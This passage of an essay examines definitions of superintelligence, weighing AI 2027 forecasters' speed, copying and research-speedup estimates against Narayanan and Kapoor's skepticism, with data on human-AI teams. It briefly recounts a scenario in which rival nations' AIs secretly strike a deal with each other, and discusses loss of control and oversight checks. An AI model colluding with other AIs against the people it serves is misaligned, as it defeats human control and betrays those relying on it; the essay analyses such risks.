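The easier milestones can be tested in practice. In the December version, an automated coder is a system that could replace all of a company's human coders without making the project slower than it would be with human coders and no AI. A company could try this for a month. The TED-AI test is much larger, but evaluators could choose jobs at random and compare the system's work with that of experts without knowing which was which.

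Evaluators could not test a doubled gap directly, or recruit 30,000 experts for ten years and forbid them to use anything invented after 2010, so they would have to use indirect evidence. If a system took a few months to solve a problem that a large field had failed to solve in decades of work, that would be a fair sign that the system had passed the standard for that problem. Many such cases, in very different fields, would be needed to support "virtually all tasks".

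Kokotajlo worries that measurement may fail even earlier. He interprets METR's time horizon to mean that a model has a horizon of a given length if a company is better off using the model for coding tasks much shorter than that and a human for tasks much longer. A model that beat humans at tasks of every length would then have no finite horizon. But longer tasks are far more expensive to build and to time. He feared in the AI Futures Project post that METR would have more or less given up by 2027, and that nobody would be able to tell whether horizons were still rising steadily or "shooting up towards infinity".

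Because of these serious practical problems, people might learn late, or never, that a system had crossed the highest thresholds. But the problems give no reason to think that a system able to do the work of a company's whole coding staff would be impossible to recognise.

### The system or the market

"Outcompete" is an awkward word for defining what a system can do, because winning in a market is neither necessary nor sufficient for being better at the task. A worker can lose a job to a machine that does it worse but costs almost nothing. A system could also be better than every human lawyer and win no clients, because the law lets only humans appear in court.

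The forecasters don't always distinguish a company's performance from the ability of the people who work there. To estimate how far a superintelligence might exceed ordinary performance in industry, Kokotajlo pointed to SpaceX, which he thought made progress about five times as fast as Boeing. But the two companies also have different owners, contracts, factories and attitudes to risk, so the comparison doesn't show how much better people at SpaceX are at thinking about rockets.

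Narayanan gave the opposite kind of example in the Bankless debate. One surgeon may be much faster than another, but a hospital's results also depend on everything that happens outside the operating theatre. People once expected the internet to make knowledge work ten times faster by saving trips to the library, but looking things up turned out to be only one step. A definition based on results will mostly measure these other steps.

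"Outcompete" describes the system alone once both sides have the same resources and permissions. Kokotajlo and Lifland anticipate this for AI researchers by measuring the gap in skill at the relevant cognitive tasks and excluding limits on productivity, such as a shortage of computing power. The remote-job test similarly gives the system a large company's resources and time to prepare, but it doesn't say whether the system would have the licences that some of those jobs require.

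Kokotajlo agreed in the debate that capability and power are separable in principle, but said he expected them to occur together in practice because companies would lobby for permission to use what they had built. He called this a prediction about social dynamics, not about the technology. On his account, then, a system could meet the definition of superintelligence without taking over markets.

### How close the systems of 2026 come

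AI systems in 2026 can already do some very large technical tasks. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. Another run produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check.

These achievements meet none of the definitions in the table, all of which require a system to do well across a very wide range of tasks. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count even as AGI at the level of the median human.

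It is harder to say how close AI systems are to the milestones for AI research. According to the same report, the automation of that research has only just begun. Translating a large program into another language is good evidence of coding skill, but the old program already defines what the new one has to do. An automated coder would also have to handle a company's less clearly specified work. The forecasters' December model separates coding from *research taste*, the ability to choose directions, select experiments and learn from them. A system could be excellent at coding but have poor research taste.

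A company also cannot rely on its researchers' impressions. The AI Futures Project post cites an Anthropic survey in which researchers claimed productivity gains of more than 100%, but also a METR study in which people consistently overestimated how much AI was speeding up their work. To find out, a company would have to take its human coders off a project and see whether the work slowed down.

### Definitions in politics and law

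Politicians and campaigners have also needed a definition. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. It describes superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This is very close to Bostrom's definition, and it also leaves open how large a lead is significant and which exceptions "essentially" allows. That imprecision is acceptable in a public statement because its signatories only have to recognise the sort of system they oppose.

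People have to apply a law to particular systems, and companies may take them to court. In September 2025, the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, and might be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control.

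The bill's terms "matches or exceeds" and "most" set a much lower bar than the *Statement on Superintelligence* does. A system as good as people in most domains, and worse in the rest, could be a superintelligence under the bill without even being a strong AGI. A legislator might have good reason to set the bar low, since regulators want to examine a system before it can outperform everyone. But "superintelligence" then covers systems that the forecasters would place several milestones apart.

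## Speed, copying and scale

As a fallback, Alexander argues that even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nothing can think much better than the brightest humans, companies might still build AI systems that think as well as they do. The AI Futures Project post describes these systems as "operating many times faster than us and mass-produceable at will".

The fallback drops the words "far better", which caused most of the trouble with the forecasters' definitions. It still needs one comparison of ability, to establish that the systems match the best humans at each kind of work. Their advantages can then be measured in ordinary units, by timing tasks, counting copies and adding up the cost of running them.

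Bostrom's *Superintelligence* allows for this by distinguishing three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing thinking system. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Alexander's fallback argument concedes the point about quality and relies on speed and numbers. Bostrom imagines a mind running ten thousand times faster than a human one, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Such a mind need not be more intelligent than a good doctoral student.

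Kaj Sotala's 2012 paper *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* gives a longer list. (An upload would be a human mind running as software.) The hardware advantages are faster and more parallel processing. The self-improvement advantages include redesigning one's own algorithms, and the cooperative advantages include copying, better communication, the transfer of skills and perfect cooperation between minds. Sotala also lists human handicaps, such as biased reasoning. A mind no smarter than a human one could have most of the hardware and cooperative advantages. In the forecasters' story, AIs use them mainly for AI research that speeds itself up, but a company could use fast, cheap copies for any other work.

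### Faster thinking

In *AI 2027*, copies of Agent-3 work at 30 times human speed. Copies of its successor, Agent-4, work at about 50 times human speed, so they do a year of thinking in about a week. In the notes to the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that Agent-5 averages 200 times human speed, which would fit a century of thinking into six months.

The figure of 30 matches a simple comparison of words per second. In their takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect each copy to produce about 400 tokens a second. A token is a word or a piece of one, so this is about 300 words a second, while in the story humans think at 10 words a second. Engineers can measure a model's output exactly, but the human rate is close to a guess because people do much of their thinking without words.

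The time a system takes to finish a task is a better measure than how fast it writes, and Kokotajlo and Lifland use it in their definition of a superhuman coder. The system has to finish coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time that the company's top coder needs. A system that wrote 30 times as fast but needed 30 attempts would finish no sooner than the coder. The measure assumes that both finish the task to the same standard, so it cannot compare their speeds on tasks that the system always fails.

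Extra speed also improves the answers on some tasks, such as chess. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that this is true of forecasting. They think the calculations behind a good forecast are fairly simple, so a trained team with simple tools can make forecasts nearly as good as the available data allow.

A forecaster of a single election who could study the same polls for fifty weeks instead of one would probably gain little from the last forty, though a mathematician with fifty weeks to find a proof might gain a great deal. But a fast forecaster who is no more accurate than a human team could cover fifty elections in the time the team needs for one, which would be useful to a bank or an intelligence agency.

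### Copies at the cost of running them

Each human expert takes about thirty years to produce, whereas an AI company trains a system once and then pays only for the computers that run it. Companies already serve thousands of customers at the same time with the same model.

The notes to *AI 2027* give enough numbers to estimate this advantage. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. A thirty-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so reaching that age takes about 10²⁴ operations. Agent-4 needs about 4,000 times as many to reach human performance, but OpenBrain, the company in the story, then runs 300,000 copies of it. Divided among the copies, the training takes about one seventy-fifth as many operations per copy as a human needs to grow up. A system can therefore learn much less efficiently than people and still need less computation for each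 expert it provides.

OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 200,000 copies of Agent-3. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to choose between running more copies and running them faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland think specialised chips could run fewer copies at up to 2,000 tokens a second, five times the ordinary rate.

Copying can also help supervisors check an AI's work. In *AI 2027*, when supervisors cannot follow one of Agent-3's calculations, they erase its memory of the work and give it the same problem in different words. If the two results differ, they know that something is wrong. They could not run this check on a human worker, who would remember the first attempt.

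### Sharing what one copy learns

When a surgeon masters a new technique, her colleagues still have to practise it themselves. Copies of an AI system can pass on a skill much more directly, because what each copy has learned is stored as numbers that a computer can transmit.

*AI 2027* includes several examples of this. OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day, using data that the previous day's version generated. Agent-3 has memory banks, some for a single task and others shared by every copy working for the same company or in the same kind of job. In June 2027, when OpenBrain's human researchers propose an idea, they often get back a report that copies of Agent-3 tested it thoroughly three weeks earlier and found it unpromising.

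Pooling experience works best when many short experiences can replace one long one. If 100,000 copies each follow a different patient for a week after an operation, together they will learn a great deal about the first week but nothing about the tenth year. This gives some support to a view that Asterisk attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor, that a lack of real-world data could hold back self-improving AI. Pooling also spreads errors along with skills. If one copy draws a false lesson and the others adopt it, no copy is left to notice the mistake.

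The forecasters reply that AI systems may come to need much less data. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not safely speed up the cars' practice on real roads. In the AI Futures Project post, Alexander answers that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so any natural limit on how fast driving can be learned must be very high. He also notes that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how efficiently a system would have to learn before it could get something useful from them.

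A commenter on the post, who had taught adults to ride motorcycles, doubted that efficient learning explains how teenagers can learn to drive in twenty hours. To turn a motorcycle, riders must move the handlebars in a way that feels backwards, yet learners do this correctly without being taught, usually without realizing it. The commenter suggested that people may already have the necessary circuits and only need to connect them to a new machine. If so, the twenty hours don't show how little data a machine would need to learn to drive from scratch.

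### Coordination

Large human organisations spend much of their effort on keeping people informed and working toward the same goals. A group of ten has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk, while a group of 300,000 has about 45 billion. Large organisations therefore pass information through managers and departments, and lose some of it at each step. A memory that every member could read would reduce that loss.

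The forecasters also expect copies to agree about aims. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the copies of Agent-4 as far more alike than the members of any human organisation, with hardly any factions. Individual copies do not mind being shut down, because OpenBrain routinely shuts copies down during research. By November 2027, 400,000 copies of Agent-5 work together "as a near-perfect hive mind", in a passage quoted by Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*.

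But copying a capable worker does not automatically produce a capable organisation, and the scenario in *AI 2027* allows for this. In it, large organisations made of Agent-2 copies "are not very effective", and large-scale coordination is still one of Agent-3's weak skills in March 2027. OpenBrain has to train this skill by setting research problems that a thousand copies must solve together. An evaluator could test it without a theory of intelligence by giving the same project to one copy, ten copies and a thousand copies, and timing them.

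Copying also has a drawback. If every copy has the same blind spot, no colleague with a different background will catch the mistake. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this might slow research a lot. Their "wild guess" is that copies of one excellent researcher would make progress at 0.28 to 0.95 times the pace of equally excellent researchers who differed from one another.

### When only part of the work speeds up

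Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work 50 times faster. That part now takes 1.8 days. If the other ten days of work don't speed up, the whole project takes 11.8 days, which is about 8.5 times faster. If AI can speed up only half of the work that much, the project takes 51 days, which is about twice as fast.

Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the speed-up of the whole is

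1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed-up if AI is 50 times faster | Speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 34 | 100 |

If AI does 90% of the work 50 times faster, the whole job gets done about 8.5 times faster. Making the AI infinitely fast would raise that only to 10 times, while having it do 99% of the work at the same 50-fold speed would raise it to about 34 times.

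Critics have used Amdahl's law against the forecasters, most directly in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. In the discussion there, someone on the forecasters' side replied that the milestones are meant to cover everything researchers and engineers at AI companies do to improve AI's research ability. On that reading, a superhuman AI researcher leaves no human work to slow research down. The critic had not understood the milestone that way and would never have guessed it, which suggests that the definitions needed explaining.

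Even then, AI researchers have to wait for experiments to run. They test ideas by training models, which takes time on expensive computers however quickly the researchers think. Kokotajlo and Lifland include this delay in their estimate for the superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding but leaves people to choose the experiments. They suppose that it makes coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only about 5 times faster.

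If nothing else changed, a fivefold gain would require coding to have taken up about 81% of the researchers' time. Kokotajlo and Lifland do not assume that. They expect a company with almost unlimited coding labour to reorganise the rest of its research:

- It could give its computers to the most important team for a while, since that team would no longer leave them idle while it wrote code. They put this gain at 1.5 to 3 times.
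- It could choose smaller experiments where these would do, for a further 1.2 to 2 times.
- It could check every experiment for bugs beforehand, watch it run and stop it as soon as the result was clear, for another 1.2 to 2 times.
- It could design experiments that tested several things at once, for 1.1 to 1.5 times.

They then multiply by 0.8 to 1, because the copies would share blind spots, and get about 5.8, which they round down to 5. They admit that all of these figures are guesses. But the reasoning shows the weak point of the objection based on Amdahl's law, which is the assumption that the rest of the work stays the same. A company can sometimes use plentiful labour to save on whatever has become scarce.

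The forecasters have since lowered their estimate of how much AI will speed up research before it fully automates coding. This is a significant reason why *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than their earlier model did.

### Why 300,000 copies do not do 300,000 times the work

In *AI 2027*, the number of copies is always far larger than the effect on research:

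| Month in the story | System | Copies | Speed, relative to a human | Pace of algorithmic progress, relative to research without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 30 times | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | About 50 times | About 50 times |

Algorithmic progress means better methods for turning computing power into capable AI. The forecasters attribute about half of AI progress to it and the rest to more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate. The fourfold speedup in algorithmic progress in March therefore makes AI as a whole improve only about twice as fast.

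Extra researchers help less and less because they have the same ideas, wait for the same computers and cannot start on a problem until someone has solved the one before it. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that 30 times as many researchers, with the same computers, would make about 3 times as much progress, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6 times.

As a rule of thumb, if each thirtyfold increase in researchers triples progress, then progress grows as the number of researchers to the power 0.32, and doubling the staff increases progress by about 25%. Going from one researcher to 300,000 would then multiply progress by about 59, or by about 4.5 to 770 using the ends of the interval. The rule is unreliable over such a large range, but even its highest estimate is far below a 300,000-fold increase.

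Under the rule, a mismatch in the story also has a fairly small effect. The forecasters treat 200,000 copies of Agent-3 as equal to 50,000 top coders, or four copies per coder. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland instead count about eight copies per coder, which would make the workforce equal to only 25,000. Halving the workforce would reduce progress by about a fifth.

Faster researchers run into the shortage of computers too. Someone who thinks 30 times faster has a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thinking. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of the computing power, and the median answer was 60% of their current pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, since research at the leading companies needs more computing, and extrapolated to 22% with a thirtieth of the computing power. Thirty times 22% is about 7, so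 speeding everyone up 30 times would make research go about 7 times faster.

Thirty times the speed and 30 times the staff give 900 times as much labour and, on these estimates, about 21 times as much progress. Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher multiplies that progress by 2.5, but the similarity of the copies roughly halves the result. Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 25 times as much progress.

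These numbers are based on very little data, and they change greatly with the method used. When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied their separate guesses about each way of saving time, as they had done for the superhuman coder, they got 417 instead of 26 and rejected it because it felt too high. In another survey that they cite, five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined 30 copies of every colleague working 30 times as fast. Their estimates of the overall pace of AI progress ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times the current pace.

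The figure of 25 is the most relevant to Alexander's fallback because it applies to researchers who are as good as the best humans, many times faster and available in large numbers. It would mean about two years of algorithmic progress every month until the easier ideas ran out. This dramatic effect would not require anything smarter than a human.

But the fallback explains only part of the speedup in the forecasters' story. Between March and September 2027, the number of copies multiplied by their speed rises by a factor of 2.5, while the pace of algorithmic progress rises by a factor of about 12. Most of the difference has to come from better research, since Agent-4 is supposed to choose experiments better than any human, which Agent-3 could not do. Someone who accepts only the fallback should expect slower progress than *AI 2027* describes.

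### Bottlenecks outside the system

Narayanan and Kapoor think that most of the work AI cannot speed up lies outside the AI system. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they report repeatedly finding that the parts of a job AI can do are unlikely to be the bottleneck, because earlier technologies have already made those parts fast. The remaining bottleneck is regulation or some other outside constraint. For example, air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone can see how much that costs, and more or faster programmers would not get a replacement approved.

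They also argue that the gains from faster work may cancel out. Competition in law and scientific research is so strong that higher productivity can feed an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce ten times as many documents, the judge has more to read and nobody is better off. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this growth in the remaining work, because it assumes that the amount stays the same.

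The forecasters first point to the places where these obstacles are weakest. In the AI Futures Project post, Alexander counts the AI companies among the most important users of AI. They face little regulation, their staff are very good at using AI, and nothing in particular stops them from using each new model as soon as it exists. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he adds that an intelligence explosion inside a data centre avoids most physical obstacles, such as the time it takes to build factories. On his account, the resulting systems are already superintelligent by the time they are used outside the data centre.

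That answer works much better against regulation than against a shortage of computing power, which the forecasters accept as a serious limit inside the companies. It also changes the argument, because the fallback was supposed to hold even if nothing could exceed the brightest humans, and so cannot rely on superintelligent systems to overcome the remaining obstacles. The fallback must instead rely on very fast human-level experts, who would far outnumber human lobbyists but would each be no more persuasive to a regulator than the best of them.

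The forecasters themselves expect only a modest speedup in physical work. In a note on how quickly industry could convert to new production, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the process would go about five times faster with a million superintelligences in charge, even though those systems might think 200 times faster than people. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably consider even five times too high, but that is a disagreement about a number, and both sides know what it would mean for the number to be wrong.

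### Software output in 2026

Programming is the best place to look for evidence because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. In the most striking case of speed in 2026, AI systems took 11 days to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. The job came to 535,496 lines.

That is nearly 49,000 lines a day. Ten human programmers who each rewrote 200 lines a day would need about 268 working days, or a little over a year, so the AI systems would have been more than 30 times faster. The human rate is invented, but a much higher one would still leave a large gap.

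Rewriting a program suits fast, parallel work unusually well, because the old program already shows what the new one must do and many AI copies can work on different parts at once. Under Amdahl's law, the work that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole project can go. AI could do nearly all of this project, so the systems' speed led almost directly to a faster result.

In ordinary software development, by contrast, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). A release is a version that developers consider ready for users, so counting releases comes closer to measuring finished products than counting code changes does.

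These numbers fit Amdahl's law. If coding went 2.8 times faster and releases came 1.3 times as often, coding would have been about 36% of the work behind a release. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by no more than 56%, unless developers also sped up the other 64%. The calculation treats coding activity as a measure of speed, which may overstate how much AI sped up coding, since some of the extra activity may be small changes or repairs to earlier mistakes.

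Demirer, Musolff and Yang also found no corresponding increase in downloads. Some of the additional releases may have been minor, or aimed at people who already had the program. But users also have limited time to try new software, which is the kind of outside limit Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. A system that writes code faster does not give users more time, though one that could work out which programs people want might make better use of the time they have.

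## Whether people equipped with AI can be outcompeted

Whether AI can outcompete people depends on which people it is compared with. Kokotajlo compares AI with the best humans, and Genewein and colleagues compare it with tens of thousands of experts who have only the technology of 2010. Narayanan and Kapoor think the right comparison is with a person or team using the latest AI, and they doubt that any system will greatly outperform such a person or team.

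### Ability that comes from tools

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute human power to tools rather than brains. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that modern humans, who can alter the planet's climate, are in a sense "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology. They think people can also incorporate other intelligences into their own. On this view, a doctor with a better AI becomes a better doctor, much as an astronomer with a better telescope sees further.

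They accept that biology still imposes some limits, especially on speed, but they think few real tasks need superhuman speed. When one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part with a narrow system and people keep control of the whole.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that advances in AI can improve people's performance as well as AI's. If that is right, progress in AI need not widen the gap between them. For instance, AI-assisted research might lead to better ways of training human forecasters, who would then be harder for an AI to beat.

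Narayanan and Kapoor do not always assume that people have the same equipment, however. Their denial that AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help assumes that people have the AI itself. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting elections, but these teams need only "simple automated tools". This prediction is much bolder, because a team with a strong AI could at least copy its forecasts, whereas a team with a spreadsheet would have to match them without the AI.

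### Alexander's argument from evolution

In the AI Futures Project post, Alexander gives two reasons to doubt that the best human performance is close to the best possible. One is that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded people for making the most accurate forecasts possible, so it would be a coincidence if they had evolved the ability to do so. He admits in a footnote that they might have, because the limits to forecasting are so poorly understood that they "could be anywhere", including exactly where people are now.

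His other reason, which is close to Kokotajlo's argument from long tails, is that people keep breaking records and better tools raise them further. Alexander can't say whether Mark McGwire was a better baseball player than Ty Cobb, but he is sure that McGwire with steroids outperformed Cobb without them. He says that treating the current leader as the limit is like seeing that the fastest human runs at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light.

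A commenter who agreed with the forecasters' overall case thought this was a weak argument for it. Athletes still break records, but by smaller and smaller margins, which suggests they are approaching a limit. The commenter thought Alexander should instead show that AI depends on something with a much higher limit, such as how many transistors fit inside a building.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025 that Alexander had ignored their premise. They reject the idea that biology fixes human ability, so an argument about what evolution did to the brain does not address their claim. They also found it odd that he used the improvement in human performance as a refutation, since it is central to their thesis. They said they had never meant that the unavoidable error in forecasting was fixed, since better polling, for example, would reduce it.

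The reply is fair to the argument as Alexander stated it. His steroids example even helps Narayanan and Kapoor, because it shows technology making a human better. But the argument from evolution can be repaired, because however good the tools become, the human using them still has an evolved brain, which reads slowly, forgets things and gets tired. If the AI does nearly all the work, the human may no longer add anything. The disagreement then becomes whether a person working with an AI does better than the same AI working alone, and for how long.

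Anyone with an AI can do no worse than the AI alone by accepting all its answers, but a person who does this contributes nothing to the result and may delay it. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this problem and expect that requiring a human to approve every AI action would usually either turn the human into a rubber stamp or be "outcompeted by a less safe solution". They therefore prefer other kinds of oversight, such as audits and monitoring that alerts people when something goes wrong.

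### Human and computer teams in chess

Chess players were among the first to test partnerships between people and computers. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later, Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Both players were stronger with a computer, but Kasparov lost most of his advantage because Topalov's computer could spot tactics that Topalov might have missed.

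In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won against a field that included grandmasters with their own computers. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine could matter more than the strength of the player. For years afterwards, people cited the result as evidence that a human and a computer would beat a computer alone.

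But chess programs kept improving. Narayanan and Kapoor now concede that in a chess team "the human can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI". People therefore still contributed for some years after computers overtook the world champion, but eventually they added little.

If most tasks are unlike chess, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, the history of human-computer chess teams is no guide to how long people will remain useful in medicine or law. But it does show that a period in which such teams beat computers playing alone can end.

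### Experiments on people working with AI

Researchers have also tested human-AI partnerships on many other tasks. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes two results that people often confuse: *augmentation*, where a person with an AI does better than the person alone, and *synergy*, where the two together do better than either alone. Only synergy shows that the person is still adding something the AI lacks.

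In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), they found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives the example of a judgement task in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%.

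A little arithmetic shows why a strong AI is hard to improve on. Suppose the AI is right a share *a* of the time. The person corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers but also spoils a share *w* of its right ones. The team is then right this often:

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

The team's accuracy is higher than *a* only if *c* is more than a/(1 − a) times *w*. If the AI is right 73% of the time, a person improves on it only by correcting wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they spoil right ones. People who corrected 30% of the wrong answers and spoiled a sixth of the right ones would lower the team's accuracy to 69%, as in the example. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the required ratio is 99. Someone who spoiled one right answer in a hundred would have to correct 99% of the wrong ones to break even.

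So people become less useful as an AI improves, even if they get no worse at checking it. They may also get worse at checking it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that people can become less vigilant after seeing many accurate answers.

The 2024 results are now outdated, since the experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes two qualifications. Vaccaro and her colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Teams also tended to lose performance when making decisions but gain when creating content, such as writing, where a person can keep the good parts and rewrite the rest.

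The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) reports much the same pattern from a far larger collection:

| Comparison, in standard deviations | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The loss in the second row looks larger in 2026, but the confidence interval runs from −0.52 to −0.18, so the loss may not have changed. Results also varied widely between studies. Of the 1,955 results behind the first row, only 171 (about 9%) came from studies that also tested the AI alone, so most research on people working with AI cannot show whether the people were needed.

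### What the experiments leave out

People might do better with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI, for instance by telling them which answers had been right. People and AI worked together somewhat better in the studies that gave this feedback. When the AI explained its answers, people and AI together did better than either alone if people received feedback, but worse than the better of the two if they did not.

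This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on mastering tools, because a few hours in an experiment is little time to master one. The finding is tentative, though, and useful practice is easier to get in some jobs than in others. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but a diplomat may never learn whether different advice would have prevented a war.

The experiments also tend to measure how well a person and an AI do a task that somebody else has defined. Narayanan and Kapoor expect human work to move to the boundaries between AI systems, where people will specify tasks and oversee the results. They point out that anyone who has outsourced software development knows how much effort it takes to specify exactly what is wanted.

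People could keep the role of choosing goals even if AI outcompeted them at other work. A homeowner who knows nothing about building still decides where the kitchen goes, however good the architect is. But the homeowner is not competing with the architect at designing houses. If people keep only the choice of goals, a forecaster could say that AI has outcompeted them at all the other work, which is close to what the forecasters mean by superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that choosing goals is the part that matters most, and that people would still be in charge.

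The comparison also assumes that the AI serves the person using it. Unlike a telescope, the AI systems that worry the forecasters have interests of their own. In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, as Alexander describes it, China and the United States each rely on an AI to defend them against the other, and the two AIs make a deal with each other instead. In that case, giving both sides better AI leaves both worse off. Whether AI helps people compete therefore depends partly on whether they can keep control of it.

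### Firms, markets and states

Some critics object instead that companies, markets and governments already do things that no individual could do or even understand. No single person could organise a city's food supply, for example. They argue that if this counts as superintelligence, people have lived with it for centuries, and an AI that outperforms individuals is nothing new.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi develop a related idea in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They argue that societies handle complexity by simplifying it. When the price of wheat rises, for instance, a baker has reason to use less of it, even without knowing what happened to the harvest. Markets, bureaucracies and democracies rely on such simplifications, and together they let people solve problems at a scale no earlier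 society could. Farrell and Shalizi call the result an "anthology intelligence", a term they borrow from the economist Brad DeLong. They regard large language models as another technology of this kind, because the models summarise an enormous body of human writing and make it usable.

This gives the objection only partial support. Farrell and Shalizi agree that institutions can process far more information than any individual, but deny that markets and bureaucracies have anything that can reasonably be called intentions. In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell quotes an earlier essay in which Shalizi wrote that such systems "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". A market can supply a city with bread, but nobody can give it a new scientific problem and ask for a plan. The forecasters worry about systems that can form plans and carry them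 out.

A large group does not always outperform an individual either. In 1999 Kasparov won a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves. Groups do best when they can divide the work or pool information that different members hold.

Alexander does not discuss institutions as an existing form of superintelligence in his reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, but the definitions suggest an answer. Strong AGI systems, as Asterisk defines them, coordinate as well as top humans, so they should be able to form organisations. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, a superintelligence must outperform a large organisation. A forecaster can therefore accept that a company is in some sense more intelligent than any of its employees and still ask whether an AI could outperform the company.

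Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI will outperform people at one central task of government, balancing aims that have no common measure. In the Second World War, for example, the US War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. There is no agreed way to calculate the right balance, so they do not expect current AI models or their near successors to be systematically better at such choices than "collective human processes".

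Without a common measure, it is hard to rank decisions that sacrifice one aim for another, but not every decision requires such a sacrifice. If an AI's plan produced more ships and more civilian goods than the human plan from the same factories, it would be better on both counts. And if success at balancing aims really cannot be measured, critics cannot show that people do it better than AI, just as forecasters cannot show the reverse.

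### Who would hand over the power

The history of institutions does give the forecasters some support on another point. Farrell and Shalizi write that markets and bureaucracies swallowed up older, more intimate kinds of social organisation, often greatly harming the people involved. Bureaucracies came to run much of modern life without anyone having to decide that they should, because governments and companies that could coordinate large numbers of people had an advantage over those that could not.

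Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent AI from gaining power in a similar way. In their account of loss of control, a more capable system first gains more power, and then people lose control of it. They say people who worry about superintelligence are pessimistic about stopping the first step and so try to ensure that a powerful AI's goals would match people's. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the first step. Ordinary computer security already includes ways to do this, such as giving a program access only to what its job requires and shutting it down automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.

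A definition of superintelligence can implicitly include power. Suppose a system counts as superintelligent only if it beats every organisation at winning wars, elections and markets. Winning a war means changing the world against the wishes of an army, which is power in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. A system that plans campaigns better than any general would not meet this definition until somebody gave it an army. The claim that superintelligence would be powerful is then true by definition, so it isn't a prediction.

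The claim becomes a prediction again under a definition in which the system and its human rivals have the same resources and permissions. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether anyone would grant those permissions, which is a separate question.

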